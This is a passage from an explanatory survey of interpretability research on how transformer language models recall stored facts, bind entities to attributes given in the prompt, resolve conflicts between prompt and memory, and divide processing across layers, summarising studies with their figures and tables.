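The set A contains the tokens in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words and word fragments. At the last subject token, the rate rose from layer to layer and came close to 50%, well above the rate at other positions in the middle and upper layers. The average of the subject's token vectors before the first layer had a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token lowered the rate in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

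The early MLPs therefore do more than combine the pieces of a name. But the attributes rate partly measures topic. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top predictions in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", which would suit hundreds of other players. A high rate shows that the top predictions from the state are associated with the subject, but not that the state contains any particular fact.

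Geva and colleagues then examined what attention adds to the answer position. They converted each layer's attention output there into word predictions and counted an extraction whenever the top word matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention made at least one extraction on 68.2% of prompts, and MLPs did so on 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention rate to 30.2%. When the answer position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4%.

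At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, in the predictions from the subject's state, so the heads don't just copy the most prominent word. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head directly mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, which suggests that attention weights store some associations too. Replacing the subject's states with states from early layers cut the extraction rate by up to half, so the heads also depend on what the MLPs have added.

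Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps: early MLPs enrich the last subject token with many attributes, attention brings the relation to the answer position, and attention heads in upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject. They count an extraction only when a single layer's attention promotes the answer more than any other word. In the third of prompts without a counted extraction, the answer might still come from attention if several layers each promote it a little.

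### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models do combine partial answers of this kind. They used direct logit attribution, which breaks the model's score for a word into contributions from each head and each MLP. This is possible, apart from a normalization step, because the final hidden state is a sum of everything the layers have added. A head's output is also a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

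They applied this to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They called a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its average contribution to the right answer came from the subject as from the relation. Relation heads were the reverse, and mixed heads fell between the two.

Subject heads raise the scores of the Colosseum's attributes, including some that are irrelevant to the question. Relation heads raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. The MLPs at the answer position also raise the scores of many countries, without singling out the right one. The table uses invented scores for three possible answers to show how these contributions could combine.

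| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLPs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Either row alone gives Italy a probability of 0.49, tied with one of the other words, but together they give it 0.91. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of a network could add 1 if the number is even, another could add 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5, so the total is positive only when the number is divisible by both 2 and 3.

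Pythia's actual predictions show traces of the same process. For the Colosseum prompt, the top three words among those the researchers checked were Italy, Albania and Rome. Some subject heads also promote "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where it can't be the answer.

These results complicate the idea that a fact is located at one token. Much of the support for "Italy" comes from the words "in the country of" and would be there for any building. That support doesn't help the model choose between Italy and Spain, because it raises the scores of both. The information that separates them has to come from the subject, as the hypothesis requires. Measuring only how likely the answer becomes mixes the two kinds of support, whereas comparing two countries mostly isolates the subject's contribution.

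Mixed heads are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They get support specifically for the right answer from the relation's tokens, apparently because earlier attention has copied information about the subject there. By the time these heads act, part of the fact is available at several positions. Chughtai and colleagues did not study this copying rigorously or measure how much each mechanism matters. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia, but their cut-off ratio of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, and direct logit attribution leaves out anything a head contributes through later layers.

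### Splitting each head's output by token

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used a similar decomposition to ask where information about the relation comes from. For a head h, with t as the answer position and j as any position it attends to, the contribution is:

Δ_h(t) = Σ_j Δ_h(t, j), where Δ_h(t, j) = W_h (A_h(t, j) V_h(j))

Here A_h(t, j) is the attention weight, V_h(j) is the vector that the head reads from position j, and W_h maps the result into the residual stream. The term for the last subject token shows what the head moves from that position.

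Each prompt was an instruction to fill in the blanks, followed by a sentence with two entities blanked out. Popovič and Färber saved the contributions just before the model wrote the second entity. They then trained linear probes to tell which of five relations the sentence expressed, with five training examples per relation. The table shows the accuracy for four instruction-tuned models. Guessing would give 20%.

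| Input to the probe | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state after attention | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Contribution of each head | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Contribution of each head, last subject token only | 65.0% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Same, added up over heads | 59.6% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.6% |

The last subject token helps identify the relation, perhaps because the name of a star suggests a constellation. But the probes lose about 25 points without the other tokens, as expected if the relation reaches the answer position mainly from the words that express it. A difference in probe power doesn't explain the drop from the second row to the third, since both use separate heads.

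When the probes had to choose among all 16 relations, their performance varied a lot by relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Precision tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects and for those whose subject and object are often linked in other ways. Popovič and Färber also traced the probes' decisions to individual words. For a sentence about a bridge over a river, both "crosses" and "bridge" scored highly, although "bridge" merely tends to occur with that relation. Only 5% to 8% of errors seemed to result from such word associations.

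Popovič and Färber stress that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's. The probes also had to recognize a relation stated in the prompt, which is easier than recalling a particular object. The results support the second of Geva's three steps but don't settle whether the object itself is already present at the subject.

### A fact researchers could read but not explain

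Better evidence on that point comes from a study of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain how Pythia-2.8B does this, down to individual neurons. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

The researchers found that one attention head, in layer 16, accounts for most of the extraction. It attends to the last token of the athlete's name, and its effect on the three possible answers is nearly linear. They therefore multiplied the head's weights by the model's output weights for the three sports, which gave a probe that needed no training. The probe identified the sport for 98% of the athletes when applied to the last token of the name at layer 16, and for about 90% as early as layer 6.

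The sport is therefore present at the subject well before the head in layer 16 reads it. The probe's accuracy fell only slightly when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model seems to retrieve the sport whenever it processes the name, even without a question about it.

Further simplification narrowed the lookup to a few layers. Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name, and MLPs 2 to 6 then produce the sport, which isn't readable from the combined name alone. Causal tracing had not separated these two stages. When the researchers removed the rest of the prompt and all later attention within the name, the probe still reached 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers. The result covers only three sports, though, and picking one of three is much easier than recalling a city.

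Nanda and colleagues could not work out how these MLPs produce the sport. They first considered a simple scheme in which certain neurons respond to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly write out everything the model has stored about him. Three results contradicted it:

- The MLPs depended on each other's outputs, so the lookup takes more than one step.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
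- Neurons that wrote the sport were already receiving a signal specific to the full name, so earlier neurons must have combined its parts.

In a second scheme, early MLPs give each full name an arbitrary code that doesn't resemble the codes for similar names, and later MLPs look the code up. This would stop the model from predicting that a "Michael Duncan" plays basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. The MLPs did make the representation of a full name differ from the sum of its parts. But the sport became steadily easier to read across the layers that should only have been producing codes, and even the earliest of these MLPs responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Nanda and colleagues therefore rejected the strict version of the scheme, but suspected that some of it is right.

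*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized account of recall in which a feature for Michael Jordan activates stored weights, which add features such as "plays basketball". In Pythia, however, no single layer or small set of neurons performs the lookup. Nanda and colleagues think this is to be expected of memorization, because Tim Duncan's sport has nothing to do with George Brett's, so there is no rule to find and no reason to expect training to produce meaningful intermediate steps. Nanda later described the results as "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability.

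### Facts in the shape of the embeddings

The MLPs may be hard to interpret because some of what looks like a table of facts in their weights is a way of selecting from the representation they receive. An earlier paper, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2025), treats the weights as the store. It proves that a small transformer can recall every fact if the number of attention or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) examined the alternative, that the MLPs select from the representation.

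They imagine N subjects and R relations, where every subject has one answer per relation. The embedding of a subject, meaning its starting vector, contains a code for each of its R answers. The MLP only has to let through the code for the relation in question. A simple gate can do this:

output = ReLU(x + g − 1)

Each bit x of a code has a gate g. The output is x if g is 1, and 0 if g is 0. The relation in the prompt sets g to 1 for the bits of one code and to 0 for the bits of the others.

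Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding of 6R log N + 1 numbers is enough, with an MLP whose width also grows in proportion to R log N. Doubling the subjects from 4,096 to 8,192 increases log N by a twelfth. The proof moves the facts from the MLP into the embeddings but doesn't compress them, because every new subject still needs its own embedding. Another version of the proof replaces the MLP with one attention head per relation, much like subject heads that each specialize in one kind of attribute.

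To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings memorized every fact with 128 dimensions, while models with fixed random embeddings needed 512. In the models with trainable embeddings, a linear map for each relation could read the answer from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. The codes for different answers shared dimensions instead of occupying separate blocks, so the embedding held its answers in superposition.

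To test what the MLP had learned, they then froze a trained model, replaced every fact with a new random one, and computed new subject embeddings that encoded the new answers in the old format. The frozen MLP gave many correct answers, whereas a table of the original facts should have been right about once in 4,096 attempts. In this model, then, the MLP acts as a general selector, and the subjects' embeddings hold the facts.

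Models with too few dimensions made mistakes that fit this account. In 78% to 84% of errors, the model gave the answer to a different question about the same subject, which would happen 0.37% of the time by chance. Similarly, subject heads in Pythia make "basketball" a more likely answer even when the question is about a country.

A name like "Space Needle" has no embedding of its own in a real language model, so the superposition would have to form at the last subject token in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for it there in five models. On a public set of facts that the models could recall, linear probes ranked the first token of the correct answer above every other token in the vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested. Always guessing the most common answer for each relation would succeed 14% to 18% of the time. The probes worked best between half and four-fifths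 of the way through the network.

This supports the presence of specific answers at the subject more strongly than the attributes rate does, although probes can also pick up broad associations. It doesn't show that real models use the same selection mechanism, because the causal tests cover only the one-layer model. Something in a real model also still has to write the answers at the last subject token. If early MLPs do that from their own weights, as the experiments on athletes suggest, then they still store the facts, and the geometric account describes their output.

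### More than one way to the answer

Attention can read the answer in parts from several layers, even if a single state contains it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that have to process an entity before a model can complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". It uses 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

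First, they copied the states at the entity's tokens after some layer into all later layers, which stops further processing there. The earliest layer at which this preserved the answer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then looked for earlier layers they could skip. At the skipped layers they inserted states from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that later tokens could get only wrong information from those layers.

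Most facts needed several layers, and 33.1% of the paths in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, Hochman and colleagues found a different set of layers that also worked when they allowed later layers. They did not search exhaustively, so there may be more. They also could not tell whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes.

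The final state at the entity was necessary but often insufficient. Replacing it and the later states with the other entity's changed the answer more than 99% of the time in both models. When the later layers received the correct final state but all earlier layers held the wrong entity's states, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In about half of Llama's paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one intermediate layer also had to pass correct information to later tokens.

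So attributes don't always finish accumulating at the subject before attention extracts one. Attention may start carrying useful information while the MLPs are still adding more. The results weaken the claim that a fact is stored in one layer much more than the claim that it depends on particular tokens, because every path still begins at the entity's name. But Hochman and colleagues patched all the tokens of the name together, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of the last one.

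### Entities that form too late

If early layers do most of the lookup, a model that identifies the entity only in later layers should recall less. Researchers can test this with vision-language models. Many of these combine a vision network with an existing language model, using an adapter to convert the image into vectors the language model can process. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models questions about things shown in pictures, such as which country a glacier is in. They compared the answers with those the original language model gave when it received the name as text. Where no separate language model existed, they gave the vision-language model itself the name instead of the picture.

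They discarded questions where the model failed to identify the object, so the remaining errors should be failures of recall. Tested on 1,000 questions each, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names. Some differences were only two or three points, but the LLaVA models, which use an adapter and relatively little image training, lost 11 to 18 points. The table shows results for six models when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing first.

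| Vision-language model | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, after reasoning | Picture, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

Venhoff and colleagues compared the inner workings of five of these models, all except Pixtral. When the prompt named the entity, every underlying language model relied on early layers at the entity's tokens and on later layers at the end of the prompt. When it showed a picture instead, Gemma and Qwen still used both, but the three LLaVA models relied only on those later layers. Linear probes could identify the object from Gemma's and Qwen's states at every layer. In the LLaVA models, they could do so reliably only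 from the middle or late layers onward, after the early MLPs that would have looked up the facts had run.

To test this explanation, the researchers chose 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model got wrong but its original language model got right. They copied the early MLP outputs for the entity's name from the language model into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at a random position.

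The MLP outputs already include the facts that the language model retrieved, so this result shows that the facts were missing, but not that they were missing because the entity formed too late. Putting the LLaVA model's own later states back into earlier layers tests timing more directly, because the MLPs in those layers can then process them. This corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than the random insertion did. The entity may therefore form both too late and in a format that the early MLPs can't use.

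Late recall is also possible. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths in Llama-3.1-8B that end around layer 14 on average. LLaVA-MORE-8B is based on an instruction-tuned version of that model, so such paths might explain why LLaVA-MORE-8B still answers 23% of the questions.

A model can get around the problem by reasoning in writing. Once it has written the object's name, it can process that name from the first layer when it produces the next word. The theory by Ravfogel and colleagues gives a similar reason why writing out intermediate answers helps with questions such as who the mother of someone's wife is. It lets the model solve one step at a time, whereas answering directly requires either a much wider MLP or embeddings large enough to hold the answers to every chain of relations.

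Most vision-language models improved more with reasoning than their text-only counterparts, and Pixtral-12B closed the gap completely. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute partly to its less structured responses. Reasoning also raised accuracy by one to seven points when the prompt already contained the name, so it may help in ways other than writing the name out. In experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that mentioning related facts during reasoning makes the right answer easier to recall, even when no logical steps lead to that answer.

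## How do models match facts in the prompt to the right entity?

A model can't look up an in-context fact in its weights, so it has to work out from the text which attribute belongs to which entity. For example, the prompt "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Carl loves tea. What does Bob love?" pairs three people with three foods. The foods can be arranged in six ways, giving six prompts with the same words. LDA would infer the same mixture of topics for each, but "jam" is the right answer for only two. Topic information can therefore help the model name a food, but not choose between pie, jam and tea. To choose, it needs a link between "Bob" and "jam", which researchers call a binding.

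### Binding IDs

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, called a binding ID. In the example, the states at "Ann" and "pie" would share one label, and those at "Bob" and "jam" would share another. To answer the question, the model would look for the food with Bob's label.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, with prompts that placed two people in the capitals of two countries and asked which city one of them lived in. In every layer, they replaced the states at one country's name with states from a prompt about a different country, and held the rest of the context fixed. The model then named the new country's capital for the person linked to the original country, and its answer about the other person didn't change. Replacing a person's states, at both the name and the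 token after it, worked the same way. Each in-context fact therefore depended on a few tokens, as the hypothesis predicts.

Feng and Steinhardt then altered the position encoding of the saved states so that, for attention, the two names had swapped places. The answers barely changed. When they moved the countries instead, the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom it belonged to. The label therefore seems to be part of the state itself rather than something the model infers from the state's position.

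The simplest way to attach a label is to add it:

state of attribute a in pair k = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the attribute and b(k) is the binding ID. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two IDs by subtracting the average state of attributes in the first pair from the average state of attributes in the second. They averaged over many prompts so that the attributes would cancel out. They then swapped the IDs by adding this difference to the state of the first attribute and subtracting it from the state of the second. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs.

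| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With only two candidates, a model that had lost the link between people and countries would be right half the time, so a score near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of IDs makes the labels match again and restores the original answers. In the running example, swapping the IDs of "pie" and "jam" should make the model answer that Bob loves pie.

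The IDs also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33, IDs estimated from the same task gave 0.88. IDs from prompts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, those from prompts about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and those from biographies gave 0.47. The method worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities differently.

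The label may still record the order of the pairs, even though the model doesn't infer the label from a state's current location. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews later evidence that models assign "order IDs", which mark a pair as first, second and so on. If the state at "jam" already contains "second", moving that state won't erase the "second".

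### Looking back for the answer

A label is useful only if attention can find it again. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The model makes two copies of the same label. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the payload, which is information the model may need later. The model moves the other copy, the pointer, to the token where it needs that information. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a vector from that position with one from the current position, so a pointer that matches an address produces a high score. The head then copies the payload to the current position.

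Prakash and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. In one story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In a second story with different drinks, the right answer was the first drink, tea. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the second story into the first story, one layer at a time.

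Copying the state from a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea", so the state already contained the word. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was not the right answer to either question. The copied state must have specified something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. The same thing happened across 80 pairs of stories.

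The model must first identify which drink the question is about. In layers 20 to 34, the states at the characters and containers hold order IDs. By layers 33 to 38, the state at each drink holds its own order ID and those of its character and container. The model therefore looks back twice, first to find the drink's place in the order and then to fetch the word.

Some stories also state that one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues changed an answer from "unknown" to a drink by patching the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23, or the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those two ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places. This is good evidence for a lookback, because a new pointer works only if the address matches it.

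### By place, by word or by pointer

Two or three pairs may be too few to show how a model handles longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of entities and found that order IDs alone could not explain the answers. They distinguish three ways to answer "What does Bob love?":

- In the positional mechanism, the last token's state specifies Bob's place in the list, and the model retrieves the food from the second group.
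- In the lexical mechanism, the state specifies the name "Bob", and the model retrieves the food bound to that name.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the state contains a pointer to "jam", which the model has already obtained through "Bob", and the model follows the pointer to that word in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who loves jam?" A GPT-like model can't send information backwards from "jam" to "Bob", so the state at "Bob" can't contain "jam" as an address, but the state at "jam" can contain a pointer to "Bob". When "jam" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve that pointer from the earlier "jam", pass it to the last token and use it to find "Bob".

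All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts on which the mechanisms disagree. The running example needs a fourth person to show how this works:

- Original prompt: "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Carl loves tea, Dan loves ale. What does Bob love?"
- Counterfactual prompt: "Bob loves pie, Carl loves jam, Ann loves ale, Dan loves tea. What does Ann love?"

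The answer to the counterfactual prompt is "ale". Researchers copy the state at that prompt's last token into the run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's output then depends on what the copied state specifies.

| Content of the copied state | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The third group (positional) | tea |
| The name "Ann" (lexical) | pie |
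| A pointer to "ale" (reflexive) | ale |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | jam |

The answer "ale" is ambiguous because the copied state might contain the word itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the counterfactual answer with a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod". The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. This suggests that the state at the usual layer held a pointer that matched nothing in the original prompt, and that the state one layer later held the answer itself.

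The researchers also separated the lexical and reflexive mechanisms by blocking attention. On questions that require the reflexive mechanism, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the query word in layers 8 to 12 from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. On questions that can use the lexical mechanism, they blocked the query word from attending to any of the listed entities in any layer. Accuracy was still 90%, because the name in the question is enough to start a lexical search.

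### More groups, weaker positions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. They consistently found that the positional mechanism determined the answer when it specified the first or last group, but when it specified a middle group out of 20, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the specified one, so the model seems to represent position only approximately. For example, it may represent a food as about tenth without distinguishing the tenth from the eleventh.

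The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and compensate for this imprecision. Which one matters more depends on the answer's position in its group. In groups of three entities, the model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first and on the lexical one when it came last.

The decline in the middle became steeper as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the researchers padded the short lists with filler sentences to make all prompts the same length. The results for each number of groups stayed much the same, so the number of groups matters more than the length. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. This may partly explain why models make poor use of information in the middle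 of long prompts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers from the three signals. Suppose the copied state specifies group P by place, group L by word and group R by pointer. Their formula gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex [i = L] + w_ref [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on group P, with a width σ that depends on P. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref vary with the group. On held-out cases in Gemma-2-2B, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that the model always picks group P gave 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a sharp peak lowered the similarity to 0.85.

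These figures are for cases where the signals conflict. In a normal prompt the signals agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them point to the same entity, the model almost always chose it. So a weak positional signal doesn't mean the model usually gets the middle of a list wrong.

The number of bindings a model can handle in practice also varies widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, looked for the number of pairs at which a model's accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with one pair. Across 29 models, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the highest they could measure. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. In the Pythia family, it stayed between 3 and 6 for models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't guarantee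 a large capacity.

### Position or content?

The balance between place and content also depends on a model's design. Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Some newer models apply it differently in different layers or leave it out of some. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) call these models hybrids in *Shifting Mechanisms*. They repeated the patching experiment with 20 groups on 22 models. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B, which uses standard rotary encoding, and for 22% in the hybrid Gemma-4-2B.

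Every standard model had a higher ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers than every hybrid, though the gap was small. The lowest ratio among standard models was 0.59 (a positional share of 37%), and the highest among hybrids was 0.53 (35%). Because the models also differed in training data and size, Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models with the same training settings. One applies rotary encoding and full attention in every layer. The other two limit attention in half of their layers to a window of 128 tokens, and one of these uses rotary encoding only in the windowed layers.

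| Rotary encoding | Attention | Ratio of positional to other answers | Probe for place in the list | Retrieving several items | Choosing among similar keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Full | 0.30 | 94.8% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| All layers | Half the layers windowed | 0.40 | 91.6% | 38.4% | 75.4% |
| Windowed layers only | Half the layers windowed | 0.14 | 82.7% | 85.7% | 57.4% |

Restricting position encoding to the windowed layers made a group's place harder to decode and halved the positional ratio. A probe for the object paired with each answer stayed at about 99% in all three models, so the content information was intact. Enouen and Galhotra argue that relying on content helps a model find several relevant items but makes it confuse similar ones. The results fit the first claim well, but the second is less certain because windowed attention alone also made similar keys harder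 to tell apart. After further training on longer texts, windowed attention alone lowered the score on similar keys from 82.6% to 57.4% but barely changed the positional ratio.

For in-context facts, "position" can mean a place in the grid of hidden states or a place in the list of facts. The facts depend on particular positions in the grid, since changing the hidden states at one country changes one fact but not the other. A model can find a fact by its place in the list, by the name in the question, or by following a pointer to the answer. The last two methods contribute more in the middle of long lists and in hybrid models.

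### When the bindings change

If Ann and Bob exchange their food, a model could update both bindings immediately or wait until it has to answer a question about them. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied this with prompts in which one box holds a rabbit and another a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. In Gemma-2-9B, patching the last token affected the answer more than patching the end of the sentence about the swap. Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the sock's first mention in the prompt. The model therefore seems to leave the original bindings in place and apply the swap mainly when it answers.

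Oh and Demberg also found that 38 of the model's 672 attention heads account for most of its ability to choose the right object. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, the model chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% when they kept random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads determines which position in the prompt the model reads from. When they copied this group's attention weights from a prompt whose answer was in a different box, the score of the object in that box rose by 6.79.

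*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also suggests that models retrieve a binding from the earlier text as needed. In texts that gave two entities different colours, a probe at one entity read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's. The difference was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.09 in Pythia, and it vanished within about 16 filler sentences. A probe at an entity's name can therefore miss a binding that the model can still recover from the sentence that stated it.

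### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A fact in the prompt can also compete with one stored in the model. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the prompt's false answer ("Google" in this example) above the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

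They converted intermediate states into word predictions to see where each answer appeared. In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer was strongest at the subject, "iPhone", and the false one at the word "Google". In later layers, both were strongest at the last position. Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the false answer's lead, mostly in the last seven of the 12 layers.

Much of the push towards each answer came from a few heads. Two heads supplied 75% of layer 7's push towards the false answer, and two others supplied 65% of layer 9's. One head in layer 10 supplied 33% of all the support for the true answer, and one in layer 11 supplied 37%. Surprisingly, these two heads also attend mainly to "Google". They favour the true answer because they lower the score of "Google" more than they raise that of "Apple". Disabling both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.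 Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%. In Pythia, the same multiplication applied to three heads raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* but found problems with the data. For 4,821 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts, the model didn't rank the true answer first even without the false statement, so there was often no clear stored fact to compete with that statement. After they removed such prompts, GPT-2 still gave the true answer only 5% of the time.

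The evidence was weaker for the claim that the true answer appears at the subject. Many prompts asked who makes products such as the "Honda Aviator", whose names contain the answer. In prompts about arts and entertainment, where names rarely reveal the answer, the true answer was not strong at the subject. The subject's state may still hold the fact, since attention can extract an answer that ranks low in the word predictions from that state.

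The wording also favoured the false answer, because the model could produce it by repeating the previous sentence. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer 50% of the time. Much of the original 96% therefore reflects copying a sentence rather than binding "Google" to "iPhone". Boosting the same two heads on these questions cut false answers from 50% to 4% but raised true answers only from 50% to 64%. The remaining answers were other words. This fits the idea that the heads suppress the copied word without recalling the fact.

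The two heads worked best on a few subjects, such as cars and computers. The researchers found no comparably specialized heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the head that most favoured the false answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to at most 22%.

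## What is special about the middle layers?

GPT-2 XL recalls many facts in its middle layers, but topic probes did about equally well at every depth. To find out whether the middle layers have a distinct role, researchers have studied how layers at each depth process text in general.

### Four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues proposed that GPT-like models process text in four stages. They compared models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

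| Stage | Layers | What the layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few | Combine pieces of words and names |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle | Build up information about meaning |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn that information into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Last few | Remove unlikely candidates |

In the first stage, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens. One head in layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, for example, moves information to the last piece of long words such as "refurbishments".

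For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. When they converted the middle layers' states into word predictions, the probabilities were still spread over many words, so the model had not yet used this information to choose the next token.

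The predictions narrow from about the midpoint. Lad and colleagues link this to MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular words. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth, but neurons that lower scores outnumber them in the last layers. When the researchers ran blocks of five late layers twice, the final predictions became more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen predictions.

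Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may take different paths. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) also treats such stages as coarse summaries of more uneven changes in attention and the MLPs.

### Deleting and swapping layers

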